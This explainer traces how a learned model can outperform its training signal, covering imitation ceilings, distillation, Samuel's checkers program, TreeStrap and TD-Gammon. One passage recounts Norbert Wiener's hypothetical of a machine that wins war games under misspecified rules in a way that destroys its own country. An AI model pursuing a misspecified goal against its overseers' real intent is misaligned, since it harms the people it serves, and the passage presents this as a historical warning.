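# How a Student Can Outperform Its Teacher in Machine Learning

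## What it means for a student to outperform its teacher

A student outperforms its teacher when a model does a task better than the source of its training signal. The *student* is the model, and the *teacher* is that source, which can be a person, a set of recorded examples, another model, or a slower search that the student runs itself. If a program trains on the games of club chess players and then beats those players, the players are the teacher and the program is the student. An early example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, begun in the 1950s, which learned to play better than Samuel did. Researchers have since seen the same effect in other board games, in classification tasks and in language models. The effect is puzzling because a learner that only copies would seem unable to do better than what it copies.

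### Basic terms

*Imitation learning* means training a model to reproduce the teacher's choices, as when a driving program learns from recordings of what a human driver did at each moment. The program learns a *policy*, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. At a crossroads, a driving policy might give 80% to turning right and 20% to turning left. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses a crossroads like this to separate imitation from *distillation*, the training of a student on another model's outputs. The imitator is shown only that the expert turned right, while the distilled student is given both probabilities and learns to match them.

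A *value function* estimates how good the outcome will be from a given position. In chess, it might estimate White's expected score as 0.7. *Reinforcement learning* uses rewards instead of examples to adjust a policy. For example, a program plays a game, records who won, and makes the winner's moves more likely next time.

*Pre-training* is the broad first stage of training, which for a language model means predicting the next word across a huge body of text. The lecture slides *Inference methods for deep learning* (Isola, 2024) distinguish it from post-training, which updates an existing model on new data, and from search, which uses a model to look for the best answer to a particular query. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Given five points that lie almost on a line, one learner draws the line and another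 draws a curve through every point. Tendencies that a model picked up in pre-training also count as inductive bias.

### Agreement with the teacher and success at the task

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two easily confused measurements. Fidelity is how often the student makes the same choice as the teacher, and generalization is how often the student is right.

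A student that outperforms its teacher must disagree with it on some questions. If the teacher answers 80% of questions correctly and the student 90%, they must differ on at least 10%, because the student gets at least that many right that the teacher gets wrong. High agreement doesn't prove that the student copied the teacher, either. Stanton and colleagues give the example of two independently trained models that are 75% and 95% accurate. These models must still agree on at least 70% of the questions because both are usually right.

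In practice, the two measures may not rise together. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled larger language models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They found no significant correlation between how well a student did on mathematical reasoning and how often it agreed with its teacher.

Cunningham (2023) observes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that many benchmarks treat human labels as the correct answers. A model that is right where the labeller was wrong loses a point on such a benchmark, so nobody would notice if it outperformed the labellers.

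Whether a student outperforms its teacher also depends on who counts as the teacher. Cunningham distinguishes four standards: the average error of individual humans, the error of their averaged answer, the error of the best single human, and the error of whichever human does best on each question. A student can easily beat the first standard and still fall well short of the last.

Games offer a cleaner measure, because the rules decide who won. Chess and Go players commonly express strength on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It converts a difference in rating into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a player who leads an opponent by D rating points, the expected score per game is

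E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two players with equal ratings have D = 0 and an expected score of one half. With a 400-point lead, the power of ten becomes 0.1 and E = 1/1.1, or about 91%, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games, counting each draw as half a point. A player's rating rises after better results than the formula predicts and falls after worse ones. Only rating differences within one pool of opponents are meaningful, so a 2500 rating on one website may not indicate the same strength as 2500 on another.

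### Why imitation has a ceiling

Suppose a teacher plays the good move 70% of the time in a certain position and blunders 30% of the time. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave to the teacher's move. Averaged over many examples, it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that copies these probabilities exactly has an average penalty of about 0.61, while one that blunders only 10% of the time averages about 0.76. The second student plays better, but training pushes its blunder rate back towards 30%.

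*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves that a student trained to imitate any number of teachers cannot outperform the best of them under certain assumptions. Every teacher must be equally likely to label any given input, and the student must have unlimited data and be able to represent any function. The student that minimises cross-entropy then outputs the average of the teachers' probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the student's expected reward is the average of the teachers' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the best teacher's. For example, two teachers who are right 60% and 80% of the time yield a student that is right 70% of the time.

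In a small experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained a student to copy its teacher almost perfectly. The teacher was LeNet-5, a simple image network, which was 84 to 86% accurate after training on only 200 handwritten digits. The student had the same architecture and trained on the teacher's outputs for a far larger set of images. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits and was no more accurate than the teacher.

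Many imitators do not even match their teacher. A student trains on situations its teacher encountered, but when it acts for itself, its own choices can lead it into different ones. A driving program that drifts towards the verge may have no example of how to recover, because the human driver never drifted. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) cites earlier work in which such errors compound severely. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitation learner is not, in general, meant to outperform its expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a flawed expert's mistakes limit the student "even with perfect imitation".

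### Where the argument can fail

The proof is sound, so a student can beat its teacher only if one of the proof's assumptions doesn't hold. One assumption is that the student answers with a single sample from its policy, but it could instead look many moves ahead, or draft a hundred answers and keep the best. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the AI-risk website If Anyone Builds It, cites IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which considered possible continuations as its programmers did but much faster and more accurately. Extra computation can also be used for teaching. Samuel's program trained its quick judgement of a position on the results of its own look-ahead. With this kind of teacher, the limit on the student's performance can rise, because a better student makes the next search better.

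Keeping the best of a hundred answers requires a way to tell which is best. Feedback from outside the teacher can provide this, whether from the rules of a game, a final score, or a *verifier* (a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker). *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) lists what earlier methods needed to exceed their demonstrators: many queries to a human, a hand-made reward, or demonstrations that someone had already ranked by quality. Its own method needs none of these because it ranks the demonstrations automatically. Another route, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from the demonstrations what the teacher was trying to achieve and then optimises for that goal directly. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating humans brings AI to a competent level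 on many tasks, but that superhuman ability will come mainly from an agent's own experience.

A teacher can also teach a student more by grading its work than by demonstrating. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. People can recognise a better summary than they would have written themselves. Cunningham notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the human writers apparently had no explicit incentive to satisfy the raters' criteria.

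Even plain text can carry outside feedback. The Deep Blue page also describes a hypothetical model that must predict each position of Mars in the notebooks of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded what he observed, but the model cannot see the sky, so its training rewards it for working out how planets move, which Brahe never did. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) uses the example of lists that give the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, while a model predicting the list from left to right has to factor. Both examples depend on the writer having information that the predictor lacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that teacher and student face the same input. The examples show that predicting a text can require more skill than writing it, but training may not produce that skill.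 The website cites studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

A student can also outperform its teachers by averaging out their mistakes. Different teachers make different mistakes, and the student repeats these only because it samples from the averaged probabilities. If it always gives the most probable answer instead, it is in effect taking a majority vote, which filters out scattered errors. A chess model trained on the games of weaker players can improve in this way. Averaging also helps with numerical answers. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 112, a student that repeats one of the guesses is off by 10 or 12, while a student that answers with their mean, 101, is off by 1. Averaging does not correct mistakes that all the teachers share.

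A student can also benefit when its teachers specialise. People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will, in Cunningham's example, discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist, though no single teacher covers both. Specialisation breaks the assumption that every teacher is equally likely to label every input, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the ceiling may not hold without that assumption. The drawback is that the model may also discuss astrology like an astrologer.

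A student with a better inductive bias than its teacher can outperform it by copying it imperfectly. Stanton and colleagues trained an image network on the outputs of another with the same architecture, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student became more accurate than its teacher. When they added synthetic images to the training set, the student agreed with the teacher more closely, and its accuracy fell back towards the teacher's. They point out that the gain depended on the student failing to copy the teacher fully. With a stronger teacher that combined three networks, closer agreement went with slightly better accuracy. Imperfect copying therefore helps only when the student tends to be right where it disagrees with the teacher. Pre-training may give a student this tendency, which is one explanation for why GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the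 level of GPT-2, became more accurate than that model.

### Copying a learner

Even if all of this holds for a fixed level of skill, imitation may not capture the process of getting better. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, imagines a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning, improving from random play over a million steps. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trains on the whole run to predict each next move. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then stay fixed. To continue the improvement, the transformer would have to reproduce with those fixed weights what happens when another network's weights change millions of times. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. An ideal learner with unlimited computation could search every possible program and find the Q-network's learning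 algorithm, but a transformer can learn only what a transformer can compute. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but it cannot imitate the learning process well enough to continue it through years of building a new field.

Readers of Byrnes objected that a language model is less frozen than this suggests, because it can write notes, read them back and build on them, and reinforcement learning could train it to do that well. Byrnes replied that notes don't help a reader who lacks the concepts to understand them. One objector conceded that current models were bad at this kind of learning but thought it plausible that further scaling would bring it. Another response is to keep updating the weights. Byrnes allows that such a system might work, and says explicitly that the argument does not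 show that language models can't reach superintelligence. Byrnes claims only that the improvement would then come from the updating procedure, not from imitation.

When a model improves itself, the improvement has to come from new information, more computation, or both. A Go program gets both together, because the rules define every legal game and computing more of them produces fresh data. A language model can reason at length and then train to give the same answer immediately. This adds no new information about the world, but later answers benefit from the computation already done. A model that trains on its own unfiltered samples has neither source of improvement. It is its own teacher, and by the cross-entropy argument, copying that teacher perfectly leaves it unchanged.

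## Samuel's checkers program and the training signal from look-ahead

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and a version that learned in 1955. He described its learning methods in his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program searched several moves ahead to choose a move, and it also used the results of the search to correct its immediate judgement of a position. The immediate judgement is the student, and its teacher is the same judgement combined with search.

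### Minimax and backed-up scores

Samuel estimated that a complete search of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and used a formula to score the positions it reached. The formula multiplied features of the position, such as the difference in pieces or in freedom to move, by coefficients and added the results. A positive total favoured the program.

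Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score of the resulting position | Backed-up score of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +9 | −4 |
| A | A2 | −4 | −4 |
| B | B1 | +3 | +2 |
| B | B2 | +2 | +2 |

Move A could lead to the best position in the table, worth +9, but a competent opponent would reply with A2 and leave the program at −4. After B, the program gets at least +2. *Minimax* search assumes the program picks the highest score available and the opponent picks the lowest. The program therefore plays B, and the position it started from gets a *backed-up score* of +2.

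This search is two *ply* deep, meaning one move by each side. Samuel's program normally searched at least three ply and continued if a capture was pending, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange of pieces is misleading. It never searched deeper than 20 ply and took about 30 seconds per move.

### Rote learning

Samuel's simpler learning method stored positions from actual play on magnetic tape, along with their backed-up scores. Suppose every search is three ply deep. When a search in a later game ends at a stored position, the program uses the stored score instead of the formula. That score already reflects three further ply, so if it decides the move, the new backed-up score reflects six ply, although the program has searched only three in this game. The program stores this score too, and the score from a later search that ends there can reflect nine.

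With only stored scores to guide it, the program could keep moving between winning positions without ever finishing the game. With two kings against one, for example, almost every line of play leads to a position with a winning score. Samuel solved this by shrinking each score slightly for every ply it was backed up, so that the program chose faster wins and slower losses. To save space, the program also discarded positions it had not used for a long time.

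The formula stayed fixed during these tests. Samuel had picked its four terms and their weights by comparing several versions with the moves in published master games. By 1959 the tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had barely improved. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that a significantly better middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions. The program had also followed many published games, so its good openings came partly from human masters as well as from search.

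### Learning a better formula

A stored position helps only when exactly the same position comes up again. Samuel's other method, which he called generalisation, changed the formula, so one game could affect how the program scored positions that had never come up before.

After each of its moves, the program saved the formula's score for the position. On its next turn, it searched ahead from the new position and compared the backed-up score with the saved one. Samuel called the difference *delta*. A saved score of +1 and a backed-up score of +5 give a delta of +4, which suggests that the earlier score was too low. The program should then give more weight to features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. A negative delta suggests the opposite. Temporal-difference learning, which researchers developed further in the 1980s, uses the same principle of adjusting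 an earlier estimate to match a later one.

The program did not apply delta to the coefficients directly. For each term in the formula, it kept a running correlation coefficient C between the sign of that term's contribution and the sign of delta. The update was

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N,

where s is +1 if the two signs agree and −1 if they differ. N started at 16 and rose in steps to at most 256, so that C settled down with experience but never stopped responding to recent games. If C is 0.5 and N is 16, an agreement raises C to about 0.53 and a disagreement lowers it to about 0.41.

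The term with the largest C received the maximum weight, and the program scaled the others down in powers of two. A term with three times another's correlation received eight times its weight. If C became negative, the term changed sign, so a feature the program had counted as an advantage now counted as a drawback.

Samuel supplied 38 terms, some of which combined two simpler features. The formula used 16 at a time. After every move, the active term with the lowest correlation received a mark against it. After eight marks, that term moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it.

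Samuel had little success when a single player learned while playing both sides, so he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero. Samuel intended this drastic change to move Alpha away from a formula that was far from the best but that no small adjustment could improve.

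### Why look-ahead can correct the formula

Samuel noticed that this procedure looks circular. Improving the formula requires a measure of how good a position really is, but "the only measuring parameter available is this same scoring polynomial". Comparing the formula's scores with themselves would seem to give no information about how to improve it.

Samuel's answer was that the quality of the formula matters less the further ahead the program applies it. Suppose one side's position lets it force the win of a piece three moves later. The formula may score the position as even because nobody has captured anything yet. A deep enough search reaches the capture, where even a crude count of pieces shows who is ahead. Delta is then positive, and features that favoured that side before the capture, such as control of the centre, gain weight. After many such cases, the formula gives similar positions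 a high score even before the search reaches the capture. The next search uses this better formula and can detect more distant advantages.

The new information comes from the rules, which determine the positions that can follow. Samuel observed that a formula whose scores always matched the backed-up scores would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game.

In a footnote, however, Samuel pointed out that a formula can agree with its own look-ahead and still be useless. If it counted the squares on the board, the total would be the same before and after every move, and delta would always be zero. To rule this out, he required every formula to include the difference in pieces, with kings worth one and a half times as much as ordinary pieces. The program could not change or drop this term.

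The piece term also set the program's goal, which depended entirely on the sign Samuel had fixed for that term. If he had reversed the sign, the same search and updates would have made the program better and better at give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

### Results in self-play

Samuel started the first test with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all of equal weight. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games against Beta. It played extremely poorly in the first seven games and won three, then won 11 of the next 14. Towards the end of those 14 games, some fairly good amateurs tried the program and called it "tricky but beatable". Alpha won only two of the last seven games, though by then people described its play as better than average. Alpha's win rate was a poor guide to its strength because Beta adopted Alpha's formula after losing, and so improved too.

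Learning was fast but erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest coefficient at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. Bad moves by the opponent often misled the program, because a blunder makes the earlier position look better than it was. Samuel made the corrections smaller when delta was positive, brought in new terms a quarter as often, and let Beta adopt Alpha's formula only after Alpha had won a majority of games. He also changed how the program assigned credit, because it had been rewarding the position just before a spectacular move rather than the quieter moves that had made it possible.

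In the first 28 games after these revisions, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel saw the drop in losses as a sign of greater stability, but he warned that the records from before and after the revisions were not strictly comparable, because Beta was changing its formula less often. This was partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the adoption step for some of the games. After the 28 games, the program still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner where the single king can hold out.

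In his paper's abstract, Samuel claimed that the program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote it. Of his claims, this one best fits the definition of a student outperforming its teacher. His supporting results, however, came from games against Beta and unnamed amateurs, not against himself. The standard was also modest, since Samuel later described the programmer as "not a very good checker player".

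### Games against Nealey and Hellman

The program owed much of its fame to one win in 1962 over Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's newsletter called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master and describes the program's later record as mixed.

The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* includes a much harsher assessment by Jonathan Schaeffer, from a 1997 book. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, four years after the game, and he had not played in any of the premier events. Schaeffer checked the game with Chinook, a far stronger program that his group had built. *CHINOOK* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996) reports a 14-game match in which the program lost one game to the champion Marion Tinsley and drew the other 13.

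According to Chinook's analysis, the Nealey game was a draw until White's 16th move, when Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the program make a king without getting anything in return. Nine moves later, the program made a mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. Samuel had annotated the program's move as a masterstroke, and Nealey wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep". In a six-game rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew five.

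The program did worse against the world champion, Walter Hellman. Samuel reported in his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), that in 1965 Hellman won all four games by mail and drew one hurried game across the board. Schaeffer dates the games to 1966 and says the program lost four to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury. Samuel was writing only two years after the games, but in both accounts the program was well below the level of the best human players.

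The program that met Hellman had not learned its coefficients from look-ahead. Samuel had taken them from about 150,000 moves in published games, mostly between masters. For each feature, the computer counted the alternative moves that scored lower than the master's move on that feature (L) and those that scored higher (H). The feature's coefficient was

C = (L − H) / (L + H).

A feature that always favoured the master's move had C = 1, and one that gave no guidance had C = 0. This was imitation learning with masters as the teachers. It was also much faster than learning by playing, since the computer could study 300 to 600 moves a minute but play only about one. The games with Hellman therefore show the strength of the whole program, including its improved search and its imitation of masters, and don't test what it could teach itself.

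### The plateau

By 1967 Samuel had concluded that learning from look-ahead improved the program quickly but "soon approached a plateau". He blamed the list of features, which people had written. The program could reweight a feature or replace it with another from the list, but it could not invent a new one. If two positions differ only in a pattern that no feature measures, the formula gives them the same score whatever its coefficients, even if look-ahead shows that one is winning and the other losing.

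Samuel had tried many times to improve the list. He consulted some of the best players in the world, but they could not put their knowledge into words that he could turn into a program.

Adding up the features also limited the program, because a sum ignores how they interact. For example, control of the centre might be valuable only when the back row is safe. Samuel adopted an idea from Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, and grouped related features into *signature tables*. In an early version, each of five features could favour one side, favour the other or be level, and the table could hold a separate value for each of the 3^5 = 243 combinations.

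Samuel compared the weighted sum with the tables using the same 27 features and the same master games. He measured agreement with the masters' moves on a scale from −1 to +1. The weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the tables reached 0.48 after about 175,000. Part of the weakness therefore lay in how the program combined its features, although the test did not measure games won. Samuel wrote that getting the program to generate its own features remained "as far in the future as it seemed to be in 1959".

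### Wiener and Samuel on machines and their designers

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew on the checkers program to argue that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" (Wiener, 1960). *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His evidence included checkers programs that became markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener accepted that such a program could consider only a fixed list of factors, but people who had played against these programs reported originality in the programs' tactics and even in how they weighted those factors.

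Wiener thought this was both impressive and dangerous. A machine that works faster than people can follow may do something disastrous before anyone understands it well enough to step in. If a machine learned to fight wars by playing war games whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, it might win under those rules in a way that destroyed the country.

In a reply in *Science* later that year, Samuel denied that machines transcend their designers in this way. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have come from the programmer's instructions or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

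Samuel himself had claimed that the program could outplay him, so he and Wiener disagreed only about what that meant. The checkers work supports each of them on a different point. The piece term supports Samuel, because he chose the goal and the program could not change it. But Samuel did not choose the final weights and could not have written them down in advance. In his second series of tests, learning revealed after 13 or 14 games that many terms had started with the wrong sign. A designer can specify every rule of a learning procedure and still be unable to predict what it will learn, which is enough to support Wiener's claim about skill. His warning also requires that the program's goal differ from what people want.

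Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later writings as showing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

### Learning from every position in the search

Samuel's method corrected the score of only one position per search and relied on a piece value that he had fixed by hand. Veness, Silver and colleagues removed both restrictions in a chess program described in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (2009). They started from a general form of the reasoning behind rote learning. If training could make the formula match the result of a D-ply search, a k-ply search with the new formula would be equivalent to a (k + D)-ply search with the old one.

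They found several weaknesses in Samuel's method. Its target comes from a search made after both players have moved, so it is accurate only if both have played well. The method also discards almost everything else in the search. This matters because a search includes many positions that rarely occur in real games, and if the formula badly misjudges one of them, the error can travel up the tree and change which move the program chooses. Finally, Samuel had tied his formula to the number of pieces rather than the result of the game.

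Their algorithm, TreeStrap, searches from the current position and then corrects the formula's score for every position inside the tree. In the checkers example above, one search supplies three targets: +2 for the starting position, −4 for the position after A and +2 for the position after B. All three come from the search itself, so the opponent's actual reply does not affect them. For each position, the weight of a feature changes by

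step size × (backed-up score − formula's score) × value of the feature.

If the formula scores the position after A at +1, the error is −4 − 1 = −5. With a step size of 0.01, the weight of a feature whose value is 1 falls by 0.05. TreeStrap adds up these changes over the whole tree.

Strong programs save time with *alpha-beta* search, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision. If the search has already shown that B is worth +2 and then finds that A2 leads to −4, the program can reject A without looking at A1. The search has then established only that A is worth −4 or less. TreeStrap can still learn from this limit by lowering the formula's score for A if it is above −4 and otherwise leaving it unchanged.

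Veness and colleagues tested the method in a program named Meep, whose formula had 1,812 features and started with small random weights. Only the values for finished games were fixed: 9,999 for a win, −9,999 for a loss and 0 for a draw. These values gave the program its goal, as the piece term had done in Samuel's program.

After training by self-play, the versions played a tournament of about 16,000 games. TreeStrap with alpha-beta search reached 2,157 on an Elo scale that set the untrained program at 250. RootStrap, which used the same kind of search but corrected only the starting position, reached 1,362. Under the Elo formula, that 795-point gap gives TreeStrap an expected score of about 99% against RootStrap. TD-Leaf, a later relative of Samuel's method, reached 1,068. TreeStrap with plain minimax reached 1,807, so the benefit of the deeper search that alpha-beta allowed outweighed the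 loss of exact scores.

Those ratings apply only within that tournament, so Veness and colleagues also entered Meep at the Internet Chess Club. It played about 1,000 fast games there with each of two sets of learned weights, mostly against people. The self-taught version's rating ranged from 1,950 to 2,197, which they describe as weak master level. A version trained against Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength, ranged from 2,154 to 2,338. Meep examined about 350,000 positions a second, so the ratings reflect its search as well as its weights. Meep could learn the value of a piece from scratch, but like Samuel's program it could not add features. People had designed all 1,812 of them, using established chess concepts such as pawn structure and king safety.

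## TD-Gammon: self-play compared with expert examples

Samuel's program could not invent its own features, and it needed a fixed piece value to keep its learning on course. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that had neither limitation and learned backgammon by playing against itself. He also trained similar networks to imitate a human expert, so the two ways of learning can be compared directly.

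### The experiment

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 pieces each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a single opposing piece hits it and sends it back to the far end of the board. Players can also form blockades to slow the opponent. The first player to remove all 15 of their pieces wins. If the loser has not removed any, the win is called a *gammon* and counts double.

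The dice make deep search impractical in backgammon. There are 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so every ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore depends heavily on evaluating positions accurately without searching far ahead.

Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned this judgement by imitation, using expert data. Its input included hand-made features for concepts that experts use, such as the strength of a blockade. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that the program won all five of its matches at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and became the first learning program to win a tournament.

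Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gave both groups of networks the same 198 input numbers, which encoded only where the pieces stood and whose turn it was. The networks had up to 40 *hidden units*, which combine the inputs into intermediate quantities that can serve as features.

The expert-trained networks learned from more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had chosen the best move. Training pushed each network to score that move above every other legal move. The self-taught networks started with random weights and no strategic knowledge. Each played both sides, always moved to the position it rated best for the side moving, and learned from the result. Tesauro did not expect this to work, because games between random players can last thousands of moves.

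### The TD(λ) rule

The self-taught networks used a form of temporal-difference learning called TD(λ), which Richard Sutton had proposed in 1988. After each move, the weights change by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Here w is the network's weights, and t is the position's number in the game. Y(t) is the network's estimate of White's chance of winning from position t. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives, for each weight, how fast the estimate for position k changes as that weight increases. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

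Suppose the network puts White's chances at 0.50 in the first position, 0.55 in the second and 0.65 in the third. The latest difference is 0.10. If one weight has a gradient of 0.2 at the first position and 0.3 at the second, the sum is 0.7 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.44. The weight then rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.0044, which slightly raises the estimates for both earlier positions.

After the last move, the actual result, 1 for a White win or 0 for a Black win, replaces the next estimate. If the network gave White a 0.9 chance and Black won, the difference is −0.9. When λ = 1, the rule in effect trains the estimate for every position towards the final result, and when λ = 0, it trains each estimate only towards the next one. The full-game networks had four outputs, for ordinary wins and gammons by each side, all trained with the same rule.

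Samuel's delta was also the difference between successive evaluations, but the later evaluation came from a search. TD(λ) needs no search. It gets outside information from the result of each game, while Samuel's program got it from look-ahead and its fixed piece value.

### Results against other programs

Tesauro tested the networks against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program of typical commercial strength. He estimated that beginners would win about 40% of games against it, intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.

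| Program | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | about 1% |
| Best expert-trained network, plain board input | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon, expert-trained with hand-made features | 65% |
| Best self-taught network, plain board input | 66.2% |
| Self-taught network with Neurogammon's features | 73% |

The best self-taught network also beat the best expert-trained one by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games. The standard error for that many games is about half a percentage point, so luck cannot explain the gap. The self-taught network had no hand-made features, but it still won 50% of another 10,000 games against Neurogammon.

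On 500 test positions, however, the expert-trained networks chose the expert's move more often, even though they played worse. This is the distinction Stanton and colleagues drew between fidelity and success at the task. Tesauro warned that testing for agreement with the expert favours networks that have picked up the expert's habits, including the wrong ones.

The two groups had different amounts of data. The largest self-taught network played 200,000 games of at least 50 or so moves each, or more than 10 million positions, while the expert supplied 15,000. The experiment therefore does not show whether imitation would still lose with as many examples, but it does show a practical advantage of self-play, because a computer can generate positions and results without anyone labelling them.

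The self-taught network had not yet outperformed the human expert either. Tesauro estimated that an expert would win about 75% of games against Gammontool, well above both networks' win rates.

However, the network had also learned features of its own. Tesauro examined two hidden units and found that one tracked who was ahead in the race and the other responded to the conditions for a successful attack.

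Hand-made features still helped. In the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to a self-taught network with 80 hidden units and trained it for over a month on more than 300,000 games. This network won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. It lost an all-day match to Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, by only 18 games to 13. Later versions of TD-Gammon kept the features, so they combined self-play with human knowledge of the game.

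### Matches against leading players

Expert matches are scored in points rather than games, because gammons count double and players can offer to double the stakes. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports three series against world-class opponents. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, and version 2.0 lost 7 over 38. Version 2.1 led Robertie until the last of their 40 games and lost by one point.

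Version 1.0 scored only the positions it could reach with its next move. Version 2.0 added two-ply search. For each promising move, it considered all 21 rolls the opponent might make, assumed the opponent would play the best reply to each, and averaged the results, weighted by each roll's probability. The new version had also trained on more games, so the matches don't show how much of the improvement came from search.

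Version 3.0 allows a cleaner comparison because it had the same number of hidden units and training games as version 2.1 but searched three ply, which gained it an estimated 0.07 to 0.08 points per game. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets*, Tesauro (2002) concluded that the network's judgement without look-ahead rivalled that of human experts, and that the program surpassed the best players with shallow look-ahead.

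A few dozen games are weak evidence because backgammon involves so much luck. In 1998 TD-Gammon lost a 100-game match by 8 points, largely because it doubled the stakes in one game and lost 32 points. It had never trained on doubling, which it handled with a separate formula.

Experts turned to *rollouts*, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice to compare the possible moves. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by leaving a single piece exposed on a valuable point, a move called slotting. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured moving one of the two rearmost pieces instead. A few leading players tried this and won tournaments with it, and Tesauro reported in 1995 that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play, although slotting with 2-1 returned about a decade later. Still, a student that only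 copied the experts of the 1980s would have learned to slot with all three rolls.

### Positions the imitator cannot handle

Tesauro compared the networks' styles of play and suggested why the expert-trained ones lost. They had copied the expert's patient blocking game, which often led to complicated positions, such as two opposing blockades, that they could not evaluate properly. The self-taught networks tended to run and attack instead. They may not have found the expert's strategies, but they learned to handle the positions their own play produced.

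Tesauro did not test this explanation, but it fits the way an imitator's errors compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting cost, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

J is the expected total cost over an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the student chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert would reach. The student can make its first error at any of the T steps, with a probability of at most about ε at each, and that error can spoil up to T steps. Multiplying the number of steps, the error probability and the number of spoiled steps gives T²ε.

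For example, a student with a 1% error rate would make half a mistake on average in a 50-step episode if its errors were independent. If its first mistake instead led to unfamiliar situations where every later choice was also wrong, it would average about 11 mistakes. Over 100 steps, the averages would be 1 and about 37.

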